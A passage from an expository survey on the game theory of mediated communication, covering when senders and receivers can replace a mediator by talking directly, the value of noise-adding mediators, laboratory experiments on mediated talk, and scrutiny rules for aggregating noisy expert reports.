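The receiver learns only the recommendation. If the rule calls for a random recommendation, the senders first toss a coin together. Two of them each choose 0 or 1 at random and reveal their choices simultaneously. The coin is heads if the sum is odd. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other cannot bias the result. For the calculation itself, they can split such a coin into pieces, as they would a vote, so that nobody sees it.

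In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2008), Abraham, Dolev and Halpern credit Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson with a general method of this kind in 1988. Ben-Or and his colleagues presented it without mentioning incentives, but Abraham, Dolev and Halpern consider it stronger than the results that economists published a few years later.

### Why the number of players matters

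The description so far assumes that everyone does the arithmetic honestly. With a mediator, a sender can lie only about his own vote, so he cannot prevent the recommendation to buy if both colleagues vote yes. In the conversation, he can reverse any recommendation by giving the receiver the wrong answer in step 4.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way of splitting numbers that makes such lies visible. To share the number 5, a player draws a random slope, say 2, and gives four players the heights of the line $5+2x$ at $x=1,2,3,4$, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. A player who knows only one height learns nothing about the number, because a line through that height can start from any number at $x=0$, but two heights determine the line. (Real schemes work with remainders, much as the digits above did, so that every starting number is equally likely.) If the third player falsely reports 13, the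 other three reports still lie on one line and his does not, so everyone can see who lied and still recover the 5.

With only three players, the reports would be 7, 9 and 13. Each pair lies on a different line, and the three lines start from 5, 4 and 1, so the players know that somebody lied but not who. Four players, such as three senders and a receiver, can correct a single lie, but two senders and a receiver can only detect it. To correct the lies of $k$ players, the group needs more than $3k$ members.

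### Who punishes the liar?

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, considered games in which nobody has private information and the mediator only coordinates actions. He proved that four or more players can replace the mediator if they have private channels and a record that everyone can inspect later. Two players send each message to a third, who stops the conversation if the two versions differ. The record shows who lied, and the others choose actions that hold the liar to the lowest payoff they can force on him. Forges, whose paper came out first, in 1990, used the same scheme for players who do have private information. Four or more of them can reach every communication equilibrium, provided that the payoffs and probabilities of the game are rational numbers.

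Both results rely on Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. Gerardi noted that punishing the liar may hurt the punishers, and that the player who notices the discrepancy may prefer to keep quiet about it. With several senders and one receiver, the only punishment is an action by the receiver, who may not want to take it. Elchanan Ben-Porath proposed a credible threat of falling back on an equilibrium of the game without communication. He claimed that three players are enough to replace the mediator if every player, whatever he has observed, does worse in that equilibrium than with the mediator. His threat does not help if some player gets less from the mediated outcome than from any such equilibrium.

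Gerardi found a method that does not need punishment. Three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority. A sender who lies alone changes nothing, so he has no reason to lie, and nobody has to keep a record. The method needs at least five players, because with four, everybody would know every message.

Gerardi's theorem covers all communication equilibria if every combination of private signals can occur. Two senders who both know the state never see different states, so for them the theorem covers only the rules that the receiver would obey even after reports that cannot both be true. Work on direct talk also had difficulty with what she should believe after such reports.

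Geffner and Halpern (2023) showed in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* that four players are enough even without empty threats. They chose the players' beliefs so that anyone who sees something unexpected assumes that whoever departed from the plan lied only to him, and that the others are still honest with one another. He then sees no way to stop them from carrying out the plan, and does best to carry out his own part. Their proof also covers groups of deviating players. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no group of up to $k$ players can deviate together so that all of them gain, and the players can reproduce any such equilibrium if there are more than $3k$ of them. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, there must be more than $4k$, because nobody can then tell a silent player from a slow message.

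Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, also get by with four players, by holding eleven conversations and acting on only one of them:

- In the main conversation everybody takes part, and at the end all the players simultaneously announce codes that match only if nobody cheated.
- In six others, one for each pair of players, the members of the pair never speak directly. Their messages to each other travel in two random parts through the other two players.
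- In the remaining four, one player says nothing.

If the codes show cheating in the main conversation, the players act on the first of the six backup conversations in which the codes match. To avoid an honest result, a player has to spoil the main conversation and all six backups. If he does, everyone reveals what they sent and received in those seven conversations. Honest players never contradict one another. The cheater either admits the false messages or contradicts at least two others, because for each other player there is a spoiled conversation in which he and that player never spoke directly. The group identifies him and acts on the conversation in which he was silent. Each of the eleven conversations leads to every action with the same probability as the mediator would, so the cheater gains nothing.

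### Three players cannot agree when to stop

With three players, a discrepancy shows that somebody lied but not who, so the group has to end the conversation and rely on a threat. The threat does not deter a player who has already learned what he wanted to know. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues solved this problem in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006) for players who each hold a piece of a secret and want to learn the whole secret.

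Suppose the secret is one of two equally likely values, and each of the three players has to name it at the end. A player gets 1 if all three are right, 2 if he is right and somebody else is wrong, and −3 if he is wrong. If the players have agreed to show their pieces simultaneously in the tenth round, each does best to hold his back, because he then learns the secret from the others while they have to guess.

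In the 2006 paper's protocol, the players don't know in advance which round is real. In each round the pieces are real with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise they combine into a dummy value that the players recognise only when they put the pieces together. If anyone holds a piece back, the conversation ends. A player who does so gets 2 with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise has to guess, which is worth at most −1/2. With $\alpha=0.5$, that player expects at most 0.75, compared with 1 from honesty. Honesty is an equilibrium as long as $\alpha$ is at most 0.6. The players need only two rounds on average when $\alpha=0.5$, but they have to know one another's payoffs to choose $\alpha$, and no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough.

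In 2008 Abraham and colleagues proved that this last drawback is unavoidable. Suppose every conversation ended by some round known in advance. Then there is a round in which one of the players, say player 1, loses his last doubt. In that round player 3 can send the message he would have sent if he had seen something else. He still receives the honest messages and learns the secret, and with some probability he misleads player 1. Therefore no conversation of limited length can replace the mediator in every three-player game, even if the players have a punishment.

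Ben-Porath's method for three players used a conversation of fixed length, so it could not work in general. According to Geffner and Halpern, a small change he published in 2021 repairs his proof for four or more players.

The 2008 paper also proved that the known methods need as few players as possible. Its bounds allow for up to $k$ players who collude to pursue known interests and up to $t$ others who may do anything, including act against their own interests. The table gives the smallest number of players that is enough for every game, first in general and then for two cases.

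| What the players have | Condition on $n$ players | One selfish cheat ($k=1$, $t=0$) | One more who may do anything ($k=1$, $t=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | $n>3k+3t$ | 4 | 7 |
| Also a punishment and known payoffs | $n>2k+3t$ | 3 | 6 |
| Public announcements, small error allowed | $n>2k+2t$ | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography, small error allowed | $n>k+3t$ | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography with keys registered beforehand, small error allowed | $n>k+t$ | 2 | 3 |

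A "small error" means that a player may gain by cheating, but only by an amount that the group can make as small as it likes. The method in the first row works for any payoffs and ends within a fixed time. No such universal method exists for three players.

Each bound means that below the stated number, no conversation can replace the mediator in at least one game, though a conversation may still work in other games. The proof about fixed length uses a game in which all three players act on the secret. With two senders and a receiver, only the receiver acts, so the proof does not show that this case also needs a conversation of unlimited length.

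### The value of mediation

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, applied these theorems to senders and a receiver. They measure what a mediator adds by a ratio. Let $w$ be any measure, never negative, of how good an action is in a given state. It may be one player's payoff, the sum of all payoffs, or the interest of an outsider. The *value of mediation* is

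$$M^w=\frac{\text{highest expected } w \text{ in an equilibrium with a mediator}}{\text{highest expected } w \text{ in an equilibrium of a long conversation}}.$$

If both numbers are zero, the ratio counts as 1, and if only the lower one is zero, it counts as infinite. The ratio is never below 1, because a mediator can reproduce any conversation. It has no general upper limit, and with one sender it can be infinite.

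With three or more senders, the ratio is exactly 1 for every $w$, so the players can achieve anything a mediator could achieve for them if every pair has a private channel. Counting the receiver, there are at least four players, so the theorem for four players applies whatever the senders want and however poor their signals are. The ratio compares best equilibria, though, and does not measure the effort involved. The receivers in Vespa and Wilson's experiment mostly failed to combine four numbers, and they would be unlikely to manage the arithmetic above without software.

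With two senders, the ratio is 1 if the players have a suitable punishment. Arieli and colleagues conclude from this that a mediator can never make both senders and the receiver better off than every long conversation does. If he could, the players could threaten to fall back on one of those conversations, which would leave all three worse off. That threat would let the three players replace the mediator, so a conversation could produce the same outcome. He may still make some of the three better off and another worse off.

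This argument is complete only for mediated outcomes that each sender prefers to the fallback in every state. In the 2008 paper, a punishment has to leave a cheater worse off whatever he has observed. If a sender prefers the mediated outcome only on average, he would cheat to bring about the fallback when he sees a state in which he prefers it.

In their 2022 paper on two informed senders, Arieli and colleagues replace the mediator with private channels, which they say come arbitrarily close to it if the players accept a small probability of error. However, according to the 2008 results, three players without a punishment can approximate every mediator if they can also make announcements that everybody hears, but speaking only in pairs is not enough for some games.

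### One round of public talk

A single round in which everybody speaks publicly achieves much less than a long private conversation. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) compares such a round with a mediator in games where the informed players also act. Unlike senders who do not act, each player can both lie to the mediator and disobey its recommendation. One of the paper's motivating examples is software that combined private data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them.

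In Dai and Merotto's main application, $n$ firms set prices. At a price of $a_i$, firm $i$ sells $D+d_i-\tfrac12a_i+r\sum_{j\ne i}a_j$ units, and each unit costs it $C+c_i$. Since $r>0$, each firm sells more when its rivals charge more. Either the demand term $d_i$ or the cost term $c_i$ is private information, drawn independently for each firm. They call communication informative if it changes prices from what firms would set knowing only their own term.

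If costs are private, a mediator cannot achieve this, whatever the distribution of costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price. It obeys a recommendation to charge even more only if it expects its rivals to charge more too, so the mediator must recommend high prices to a firm's rivals when that firm reports high costs. But low-cost firms gain the most from high rival prices, because they earn more on each extra customer, so they would pretend to have high costs. Since a mediator can reproduce any conversation, no amount of direct talk between the firms would help either.

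If demand is private, the two forces point the same way, because a firm with strong demand both wants a higher price for itself and gains more from high rival prices. The remaining danger is that all firms exaggerate their demand to push up their rivals' prices. Let $\mu$ be the average value of $d_i$ and $\theta_L$ the lowest, and let $R=r(n-1)$ be the extra sales that a firm makes when all its rivals raise their prices by one. Provided that demand is high enough for no firm to price below cost, informative mediation is possible exactly when

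$$\mu-\theta_L>\frac{2(D+\mu)-(1-2R)\,C}{3-2R}.$$

The condition requires the lowest demand to be far enough below the average. Take two firms with $r=1/4$, $D=20$, $C=40$ and $\mu=0$. The right-hand side is then 8, so the lowest value of $D+d_i$ has to be below 12, while the proviso about prices requires it to be at least 10. If the cost falls to 20, the lowest demand has to be more than 12 below the average instead of 8, because wider profit margins make it more tempting to use talk to raise rivals' prices.

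When the condition holds, a simple rule works. Each firm tells the mediator whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If all say "below", he sometimes announces this. In every other case he sends the same message, whatever the firms reported. A firm that reports low demand faces lower rival prices on average, but it sometimes learns that its rivals have low demand too, which helps it set its own price. A firm that reports high demand faces higher rival prices and learns nothing more. The firm with the lowest demand cares least about its rivals' prices, so it is the easiest to compensate with information.

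Public talk offers no such compensation. Each firm hears all the other firms' messages whatever it says itself, so its own message affects only its rivals' prices. Every firm therefore sends the message that raises those prices the most, and the messages convey no information. In the example with a cost of 40, public talk could be informative only if the lowest demand were more than 12.9 below the average, but the proviso about prices limits the gap to 10. Dai and Merotto proved that public talk is uninformative in every market of this kind that meets the proviso, including those where a mediator can help.

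The theorems on replacing a mediator concern finite games, and prices here can be any number. But the cutoff rule uses only yes-or-no reports, a random choice and two possible announcements, so four or more firms with private channels could presumably carry it out without a mediator.

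## One sender and a mediator who adds noise, 2004–2026

A mediator who hears several senders can combine or compare their reports, but with one sender he has a single report and nothing to check it against. He can leave out details, but the sender could do that himself by speaking vaguely. The mediator's contribution is noise. He can alter the report at random, with probabilities that everybody knows in advance and the sender cannot influence.

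### Two actions

If the receiver has only two actions, noise helps neither her nor the sender. Except in states where the sender is indifferent, the mediator's advice can depend only on which action the sender prefers. In every state where he prefers action 1, an honest report must lead to it with at least as high a probability as any false report, so all these states lead to action 1 with the same probability $t_+$, the highest the rule offers. Likewise, all the states where he prefers action 0 lead to action 1 with the same probability $t_-$, the lowest the rule offers.

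Let $E_+$ be the receiver's gain from action 1 over action 0, weighted by the prior probabilities and summed over the states where the sender wants action 1. Let $E_-$ be the same sum over the other states. The obedience conditions are then

$$t_+E_+ + t_-E_-\ \ge\ 0,\qquad (1-t_+)E_+ + (1-t_-)E_-\ \le\ 0.$$

If $t_+=t_-$, the recommendation gives her no information. If $t_+>t_-$, eliminating $E_-$ from the two inequalities gives $E_+\ge 0$, and eliminating $E_+$ gives $E_-\le 0$. So when the sender wants action 1, taking it maximizes her expected payoff, and the same is true of action 0. He can tell her directly which action he prefers, and she will take it. He then gets his preferred action in every state, and she gets at least as much as under the mediator's rule.

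A mediator can still matter to an outsider. Suppose a mechanic and a car owner agree that she should replace a part only if it is worn. Without advice, she would not replace it. If they talk directly, she never replaces a good part. A mediator can occasionally recommend a replacement after the mechanic reports "good" and still have her follow the advice, so the maker of the part profits. If $w$ counts only these needless replacements, the value of mediation is infinite.

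### Three actions

Noise can help both players once the receiver has a third action. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) based an experiment on the following game. The two states are equally likely, and each cell shows the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

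Without information the receiver takes R, and each player expects 95. Both would gain if she took L in state s. But if she could tell from the sender's message that the state is s, she could also tell when it is t, and would then take C, which gives the sender 10. In state t he would rather claim that the state is s and get 80, so direct talk conveys nothing.

Now suppose a mediator recommends R when the sender reports t, and picks L or R with equal probability when he reports s. If the receiver hears L, she knows the state is s. If she hears R, she thinks the state is t with probability 2/3 and expects 93.3 from R, 80 from C and 40 from L, so she obeys. The sender expects 85 from telling the truth and 60 from lying in state s, and 130 and 105 in state t, so he tells the truth. The average payoffs rise to 107.5 for him and 100 for her.

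The coin protects the sender in state t because the receiver cannot tell whether "R" comes from a report of t or a report of s. The sender could not achieve this himself, because in state s he prefers L to R and would always send the message that leads to L. The mediator could go further and recommend L after 70 per cent of reports of s, which would raise the averages to 112.5 and 102. At any higher percentage, the receiver would think state t so likely after "R" that she would take C.

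Myerson gave a version of the same example in which a messenger pigeon gets lost half the time. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent.

### A bias of 0.3

In the example of a state between 0 and 1, suppose the sender wants the action to be 0.3 above the state. One round of direct talk conveys nothing, because he would always say "high". The receiver chooses 0.5, and her expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out how much a mediator can improve on this. One of the best rules for this bias is as follows:

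- If the sender reports a state below 2/15, the mediator recommends 0.3.
- If the sender reports a higher state, the mediator recommends 17/30 (about 0.567) with probability 45/52 and 0.3 otherwise.

The receiver obeys because each recommendation equals the average of the states that lead to it. Without noise, "low" would come only from states below 2/15, so she would respond with 1/15, which no sender wants. The mediator sometimes turns a high report into "low", which raises her response to 0.3, the response a sender who sees 0 wants. This noise does not distort the sender's choice. A low report always leads to 0.3, while a high report leads to either 0.3 or 17/30, so he reports high when he prefers 17/30 to 0.3. At a state of 2/15 he is indifferent, because he wants 13/30, halfway between them.

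The expected squared error under this rule is 0.07, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can do better. Let $\theta$ be the state, $b$ the bias, $y(\theta)$ the average action in state $\theta$ and $U(\theta)$ the sender's expected payoff there. If he reports truthfully, his payoff must change with the state at the rate $U'(\theta)=2\,(y(\theta)-\theta-b)$. If the receiver obeys, her errors average out to zero, so his expected loss is her expected loss $L$ plus $b^2$. Averaging $U$ over all states and combining the two conditions gives

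$$L=\frac{b(1-b)-U(0)}{3}.$$

$U(0)$ is minus a squared distance, so it cannot be above zero, and $L$ cannot be below $b(1-b)/3$. With no information, the receiver chooses 0.5, while a sender who sees 0 wants 0.3, so $U(0)=-0.04$ and $L=0.25/3$, the 1/12 above. Under the mediator's rule, the receiver chooses exactly 0.3 when the sender sees 0, so $U(0)=0$ and $L=0.21/3=0.07$. Both players gain the same amount from the mediator, because their expected losses always differ by $b^2$.

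The table gives the receiver's expected loss for other biases. In the last column, she can commit in advance to an arbitrator's decision. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the best arbitrator uses no noise and lets the sender choose any action up to $1-b$.

| Bias | One round of direct talk | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
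| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.075 |

The mediator helps most at a bias of 0.25, where one round of direct talk stops conveying any information. At biases of 0.5 or more, nobody can reduce the loss below 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, the mediator barely reduces the loss, whereas adding a second sender with the opposite bias reduced it to 0.019 in the earlier example of direct talk.

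Blume, Board and Kawamura found in 2007 that an unreliable channel, which sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one, can do as well as a mediator. According to Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Mediated Talk*, for almost every bias at which direct talk conveys any information, some amount of this noise improves on the best equilibrium of direct talk.

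### Making the noise in conversation

Krishna and Morgan had already shown in 2004 that two people can produce useful noise by themselves if they talk for more than one round. Goltsman and colleagues describe their method, which works out as follows for a bias of 0.1:

1. The sender says whether the state is below 0.2. At the same moment the two players toss a joint coin, each contributing a random number, which comes up "stop" with probability 4/9.
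2. If he said "below", the receiver chooses 0.1.
3. If he said "above" and the coin came up "stop", she chooses 0.6.
4. Otherwise he also says whether the state is above 0.4, and she chooses 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it is not.

A sender who sees exactly 0.2 wants 0.3. If he says "below", he gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If he says "above", he gets 0.6 and loses 0.09 when there is an early stop, which happens with probability 4/9, and otherwise gets 0.3 and loses nothing. His average loss is therefore also 0.04. The risk of an early stop keeps senders just below 0.2 honest. The receiver's expected loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator.

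Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator only when the bias is at most 1/8 or at least 1/2, and in the second case neither helps. For a conversation to match the mediator at a bias of 0.3, a sender who sees 0 would have to get the action 0.3 for certain. They showed that the receiver would then have to choose 0.3 in almost every state below 0.6 and in none above it. But a sender who sees 0.59 wants 0.89, and by posing as a sender who has seen a state above 0.6, he could get an action between 0.6 and 0.8, which is much closer. The mediator avoids this problem because he can recommend 0.3 in some high states too, without the receiver knowing when.

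A single round of conversation conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. Longer conversations can still convey information at 0.3, and Krishna and Morgan found informative ones for biases up to about 0.354. In 2009 nobody knew of any for larger biases, and Goltsman and colleagues could not rule out that a conversation with no fixed limit on its length might do as well as the mediator.

### A sender who cares only about the action

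The exact figures above depend on assuming evenly spread states and squared losses. Corrao and Dai assume neither, but they require the sender's payoff to depend only on the receiver's action, as a seller's payoff usually does.

In their leading example, a seller lists a product, such as software, on a platform with three potential buyers, two general users and one specialist. The product suits either general users or specialists. It costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to any other. Let $\mu$ be the probability that buyers assign to the product suiting specialists. General users buy if $\mu$ is at most 2/3, and the specialist buys if $\mu$ is at least 1/3. The seller therefore sells two copies if $\mu$ is below 1/3, three if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one if it is above 2/3.

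Suppose $\mu$ starts at 0.2. With direct talk the seller can expect to sell two copies at most. The platform, which cannot check his report, can do better with this rule:

| Seller reports | Platform announces "for general users" | "Unclear" | "For specialists" | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For general users | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 7/3 |
| For specialists | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 |

After "unclear", $\mu$ is exactly 1/3, and all three buy. A report of "for specialists" makes the profitable announcement more likely, but it also creates a risk of selling only one copy. Because of this risk, both reports lead to the same expected sales, so the seller has no reason to lie.

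Corrao and Dai gave a general condition for when a mediator's rule keeps the sender honest. Let $v$ be the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$. The sender is honest exactly when $v$ and $\mu$ have zero covariance, so his payoff does not tend to be higher when the receiver thinks a given state more likely. If it were higher when she believed in state 1, reporting state 1 would give him a higher expected payoff than other reports, and he would always report it. Direct talk is more restrictive because every message the sender uses must give him the same payoff. With a mediator, his payoff may vary across announcements as long as its expected value is the same for every report.

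The zero-covariance condition explains why a mediator can never close the whole gap between direct talk and persuasion. If the sender's payoff varies across the beliefs in a mediated outcome, a persuader can give the sender more by scaling each belief's probability up or down in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average. A persuader can do this because the zero covariance keeps the average belief the same. In the example, the probabilities of the three announcements change from 8/15, 6/15 and 1/15 to 6/15, 9/15 and 0, and expected sales rise from 2.33 to 2.6, the most that persuasion can achieve. If the payoff does not vary, the sender could have reached the outcome by direct talk.

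A mediator improves on direct talk only if, as the receiver's belief moves away from the prior in some direction, the sender's payoff rises above what he gets from direct talk and then falls below it. The sender gains when the receiver holds the favourable belief, and the risk of the unfavourable one deters him from lying. Corrao and Dai proved that this condition is also sufficient for almost every prior when the receiver has finitely many actions. The seller of good and bad products does not meet it, because his sales only rise as the buyer grows more confident. The software seller does not meet it either if $\mu$ starts above 2/3, because he then sells one copy and no belief is bad enough to deter him from lying.

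*The value of mediated communication* (Salamanca, 2021) gave a method for finding the rule that is best for the sender. It assigns a weight to each temptation to lie and adjusts the sender's payoffs by these weights. The mediator's problem then becomes one of persuasion with the adjusted payoffs. In the software example, each sale counts as 5/3 if the product is for general users and as −5/3 if it is for specialists. Any rule that keeps the seller honest leads to the same expected sales in both states, so the adjustment does not change its value, because 0.8 × 5/3 − 0.2 × 5/3 = 1. A persuader maximising the adjusted payoff can get at most 7/3, so no honest rule can beat the one in the table.

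The result about persuasion fails if the sender ranks the actions differently in different states, as in the game with actions L, C and R. In that game, direct talk gives him only 95. The best mediator gives him 112.5, which is also the most he could get by committing to a test of the true state.

### Mediators with interests of their own

*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) studies mediators who, unlike those above, care about the outcome, such as a manager who passes on what the board tells him. The sender first commits to a test of the true state. The mediator sees which test the sender chose and commits to a rule for passing on the result. He can blur the result but cannot add information to it.

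Such a mediator destroys information whenever merging some of the results would raise his own expected payoff. Suppose the product is good with probability 1/2, and a buyer will buy it only if that probability is at least 3/4. A consumer group tests the product and wants to publish its exact quality, but a dealer who earns a commission on every sale passes on the results. He recommends the product whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is bad. The buyer's expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 0, and the consumer group cannot prevent this by designing a different test.

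But a mediator can also help the receiver by limiting how much the sender can hide. Suppose the seller designs the test, and the dealer earns 1 from selling a good product and loses 9 from selling a bad one. The dealer wants a sale only if the product is good with probability at least 0.9. If the seller used his preferred test, which passes a third of bad products, the dealer would suppress the results and the buyer would not buy. The seller therefore passes only a ninth of bad products. His chance of a sale falls from 2/3 to 5/9, and the buyer's expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/3.

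Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy proved that one such mediator never benefits a sender who could otherwise persuade the receiver directly. Adding a second mediator can partly offset the sender's loss. If the first mediator adds noise to the information, the second may add more and eliminate the first's gain, so the first passes the information on unchanged.

The sender's commitment matters. In Kosenko's model, the sender and the mediator choose simultaneously, so the mediator cannot be sure how the sender will produce the result. That game always has an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing. A mediator may also have his own information. In *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023) found that this information can help the receiver only if it is accurate enough by a measure they propose. The same information never helps her if the sender passes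 it on.

### Mediated talk in the laboratory

For their 2019 draft, Blume, Lai and Lim had 456 students in Hong Kong play the game with actions L, C and R for 60 rounds. Players kept the same role and met random partners. Some senders wrote to the receiver directly, while others wrote to a computer that replaced half of the reports of s with the message for t, as in the fair-coin rule. The table shows how they played in the last ten rounds.

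| | Direct talk | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who admitted state t | 12% | 75% |
| Receivers who took L after the message for s | 13% | 68% |

In the first ten rounds of direct talk, 39 per cent of senders in state t were honest, so honesty took time to break down. With the mediator, it was stable from the start. Still, players captured only part of the possible gain. After the message for t, 23 per cent of receivers with a mediator took C, which is a mistake whatever they believe about the senders. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of players ignored the noise and treated the game as direct talk. Receivers could have earned 95 on average, and never less than 90, by always taking R, but they earned less than 95 with the mediator and less than 90 without one.

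The theory allows an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the mediator, so it does not predict on its own that people will use him well. Blume and colleagues reached that prediction by assuming that players start from the literal meaning of the messages and reason from there. Without the mediator, a sender who expects to be believed always claims s, and a receiver who foresees this ignores him. With the mediator, a sender does best to be honest if he expects the receiver to take the messages literally, allowing for the noise.

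This reasoning implies that the wording of the messages matters, whereas in standard theory it does not. The draft compared statements about the state with requests for an action and found no lasting difference. In the published version, *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), mediation improved communication with several languages that fitted the mediator's rule but did not improve it with one that didn't fit. Under criteria that ignore the wording, such as choosing the equilibrium that is best for both players, mediation should have succeeded there too.

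## Checking noisy experts against one another, 2009

If at least three senders know the state exactly, a mediator can follow the majority, because a sender who lies alone cannot change the outcome. The mediator's task is harder when each sender sees only a signal that is sometimes wrong. Honest reports can then differ, so a mediator who punished every mismatch would also punish honest senders. A single report also sometimes decides the outcome.

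*Aggregation of expert opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009) gives a rule for a receiver whose senders have noisy signals. Battaglini's 2004 model of such senders relied on the receiver knowing their biases. In the 2009 model, she need not know what the senders want, even if it is the exact opposite of what she wants, but she must be able to commit to the rule.

### The scrutiny rule

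In Gerardi and colleagues' example, a commander has to decide whether to attack an enemy who may be strong or weak, and she wants to attack only a weak one. Her field officers have each formed a view of the enemy's strength, which is usually right, but some of them would rather avoid battle in any case. She announces the following rule:

1. Each officer reports whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action he would most like her to take.
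2. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, she attacks if most officers reported "weak" and holds back if most reported "strong".
3. With probability $\varepsilon$, she picks one officer at random for scrutiny. If his report agrees with the majority, she takes his favourite action. If it does not, she tosses a coin between attacking and holding back.

The only reward she can offer an officer is the decision, so she has to ask him which decision he wants. He has no reason to lie, because his answer matters only if she picks him and he passes the test.

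The test works because the officers are all judging the same enemy. An officer who has seen a weak enemy expects his colleagues to have seen one too, so he is most likely to be in the majority if he tells the truth.

### What a lie gains and what it costs

Suppose five officers are each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each officer values avoiding battle at 1 and fighting at 0, whatever the enemy's strength. One of them has seen a weak enemy and considers reporting "strong".

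When an expert is not under scrutiny, his lie changes the decision only if the other four experts split two against two, which happens with probability $6\times0.95^2\times0.05^2\approx0.0135$.

Under scrutiny, the lie costs him a good chance of passing. An honest report agrees with the majority with probability 0.950 and a false one with probability 0.063, a difference of 0.887. If he passes, he avoids battle for certain, and if he fails, he avoids it half the time, so each lost pass costs him 1/2. The commander picks him with probability $\varepsilon/5$. He therefore tells the truth if

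$$(1-\varepsilon)\times0.0135\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{5}\times\frac12\times0.887,$$

which holds when $\varepsilon$ is at least 13.2 per cent. His report can also decide whether a colleague passes the test, but this makes no difference to him when they all want the same thing. Even if his colleagues had other wishes, 14 per cent would be enough.

That is a high price. When the enemy is weak, the commander misses the chance to attack about 13 per cent of the time, whereas a simple majority of honest reports would be wrong about once in 860 cases. But the price falls quickly as the officers become more accurate:

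| Each officer is right | One report is pivotal with probability | Smallest $\varepsilon$ that keeps officers honest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.0486 | 39% |
| 95% | 0.0135 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.0006 | 0.6% |

### Very accurate signals

The first theorem of Gerardi and colleagues generalises this table. It applies when there are at least three senders, each with a strict favourite action in every state. However small a departure from her preferred rule the receiver will accept, a scrutiny rule can stay within that limit and make honesty an equilibrium if the senders' information is accurate enough. Her preferred rule can be any rule, sensible or not, and need not be a majority vote.

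That generality requires one change to step 2. Suppose a judge wants to convict only if all five jurors report "guilty". A juror who wants an acquittal could then get one almost every time by dissenting alone, however accurate the others were. Under the modified rule, the judge treats reports with a single dissenter as unanimous. If the signals are accurate, the other four jurors will almost certainly agree, and then one liar cannot affect the verdict.

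The drawback is that she also ignores honest dissenters. If five jurors are each right 95 per cent of the time, exactly one is wrong in about 20 per cent of cases, so this version would often lead to a different decision from the one she wants. At 99 per cent accuracy, this share falls to about 5 per cent, and it goes to zero as the signals become perfect.

### Many senders with poor signals

The second theorem covers senders whose signals stay poor while their number grows. Under the scrutiny rule, the receiver picks any one of $n$ senders with probability only $\varepsilon/n$, so the reward for honesty shrinks as the group grows. A sender's influence on the decision therefore has to shrink faster than $1/n$. If it shrank only in proportion to $1/n$, his gain from lying would be some $c/n$ and his loss $\varepsilon k/n$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to stay above $c/(c+k)$ however many senders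 there were.

It does, as the officers show if each is right only 70 per cent of the time:

| Officers | One report is pivotal with probability | Cost of lying under scrutiny, if $\varepsilon$ were 1 | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.0227 | 92% |
| 11 | 0.103 | 0.0146 | 88% |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.0039 | 27% |
| 101 | 0.000013 | 0.0020 | 0.7% |

When the number of officers rises from 51 to 101, the loss from lying halves, but the chance of being pivotal falls by a factor of about 110. With five or eleven officers, the rule is useless because the commander would have to hand over nearly every decision.

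The proof in Gerardi and colleagues uses the share of senders who report each signal. In a large group of $n$ senders, these shares are almost certainly close to those expected in the true state. The receiver draws a small region around the expected shares for each state, and if the reports fall inside a region, she acts as if she were certain of that state. One report can move a share by at most $1/n$, so it matters only if the shares lie at the edge of a region or outside all of them. The probability that the shares lie there falls exponentially with $n$, and the proof works if it falls below $1/n^2$.

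The theorem requires that different states produce different shares and that the receiver's preferred action does not jump when she goes from nearly certain to certain. Under these conditions, $\varepsilon$ can go to zero as the group grows, and a receiver who wants the best action in each state approaches her first best.

Agreement with the majority is no longer a good enough test, though. Suppose an officer would lose 0.8 by fighting a strong enemy and gain 0.2 by fighting a weak one. He has seen a weak enemy, and he is right 70 per cent of the time. If he passes the test, he gets the action he prefers instead of a coin toss between attacking and not attacking. On average, this makes him better off by 0.1 if the enemy is weak and by 0.4 if it is strong. In a large group the majority is almost always right, so he expects to gain about 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 by reporting "weak" and 0.3 × 0.4 =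 0.12 by reporting "strong". He therefore lies, because getting his way matters more to him when the enemy is strong.

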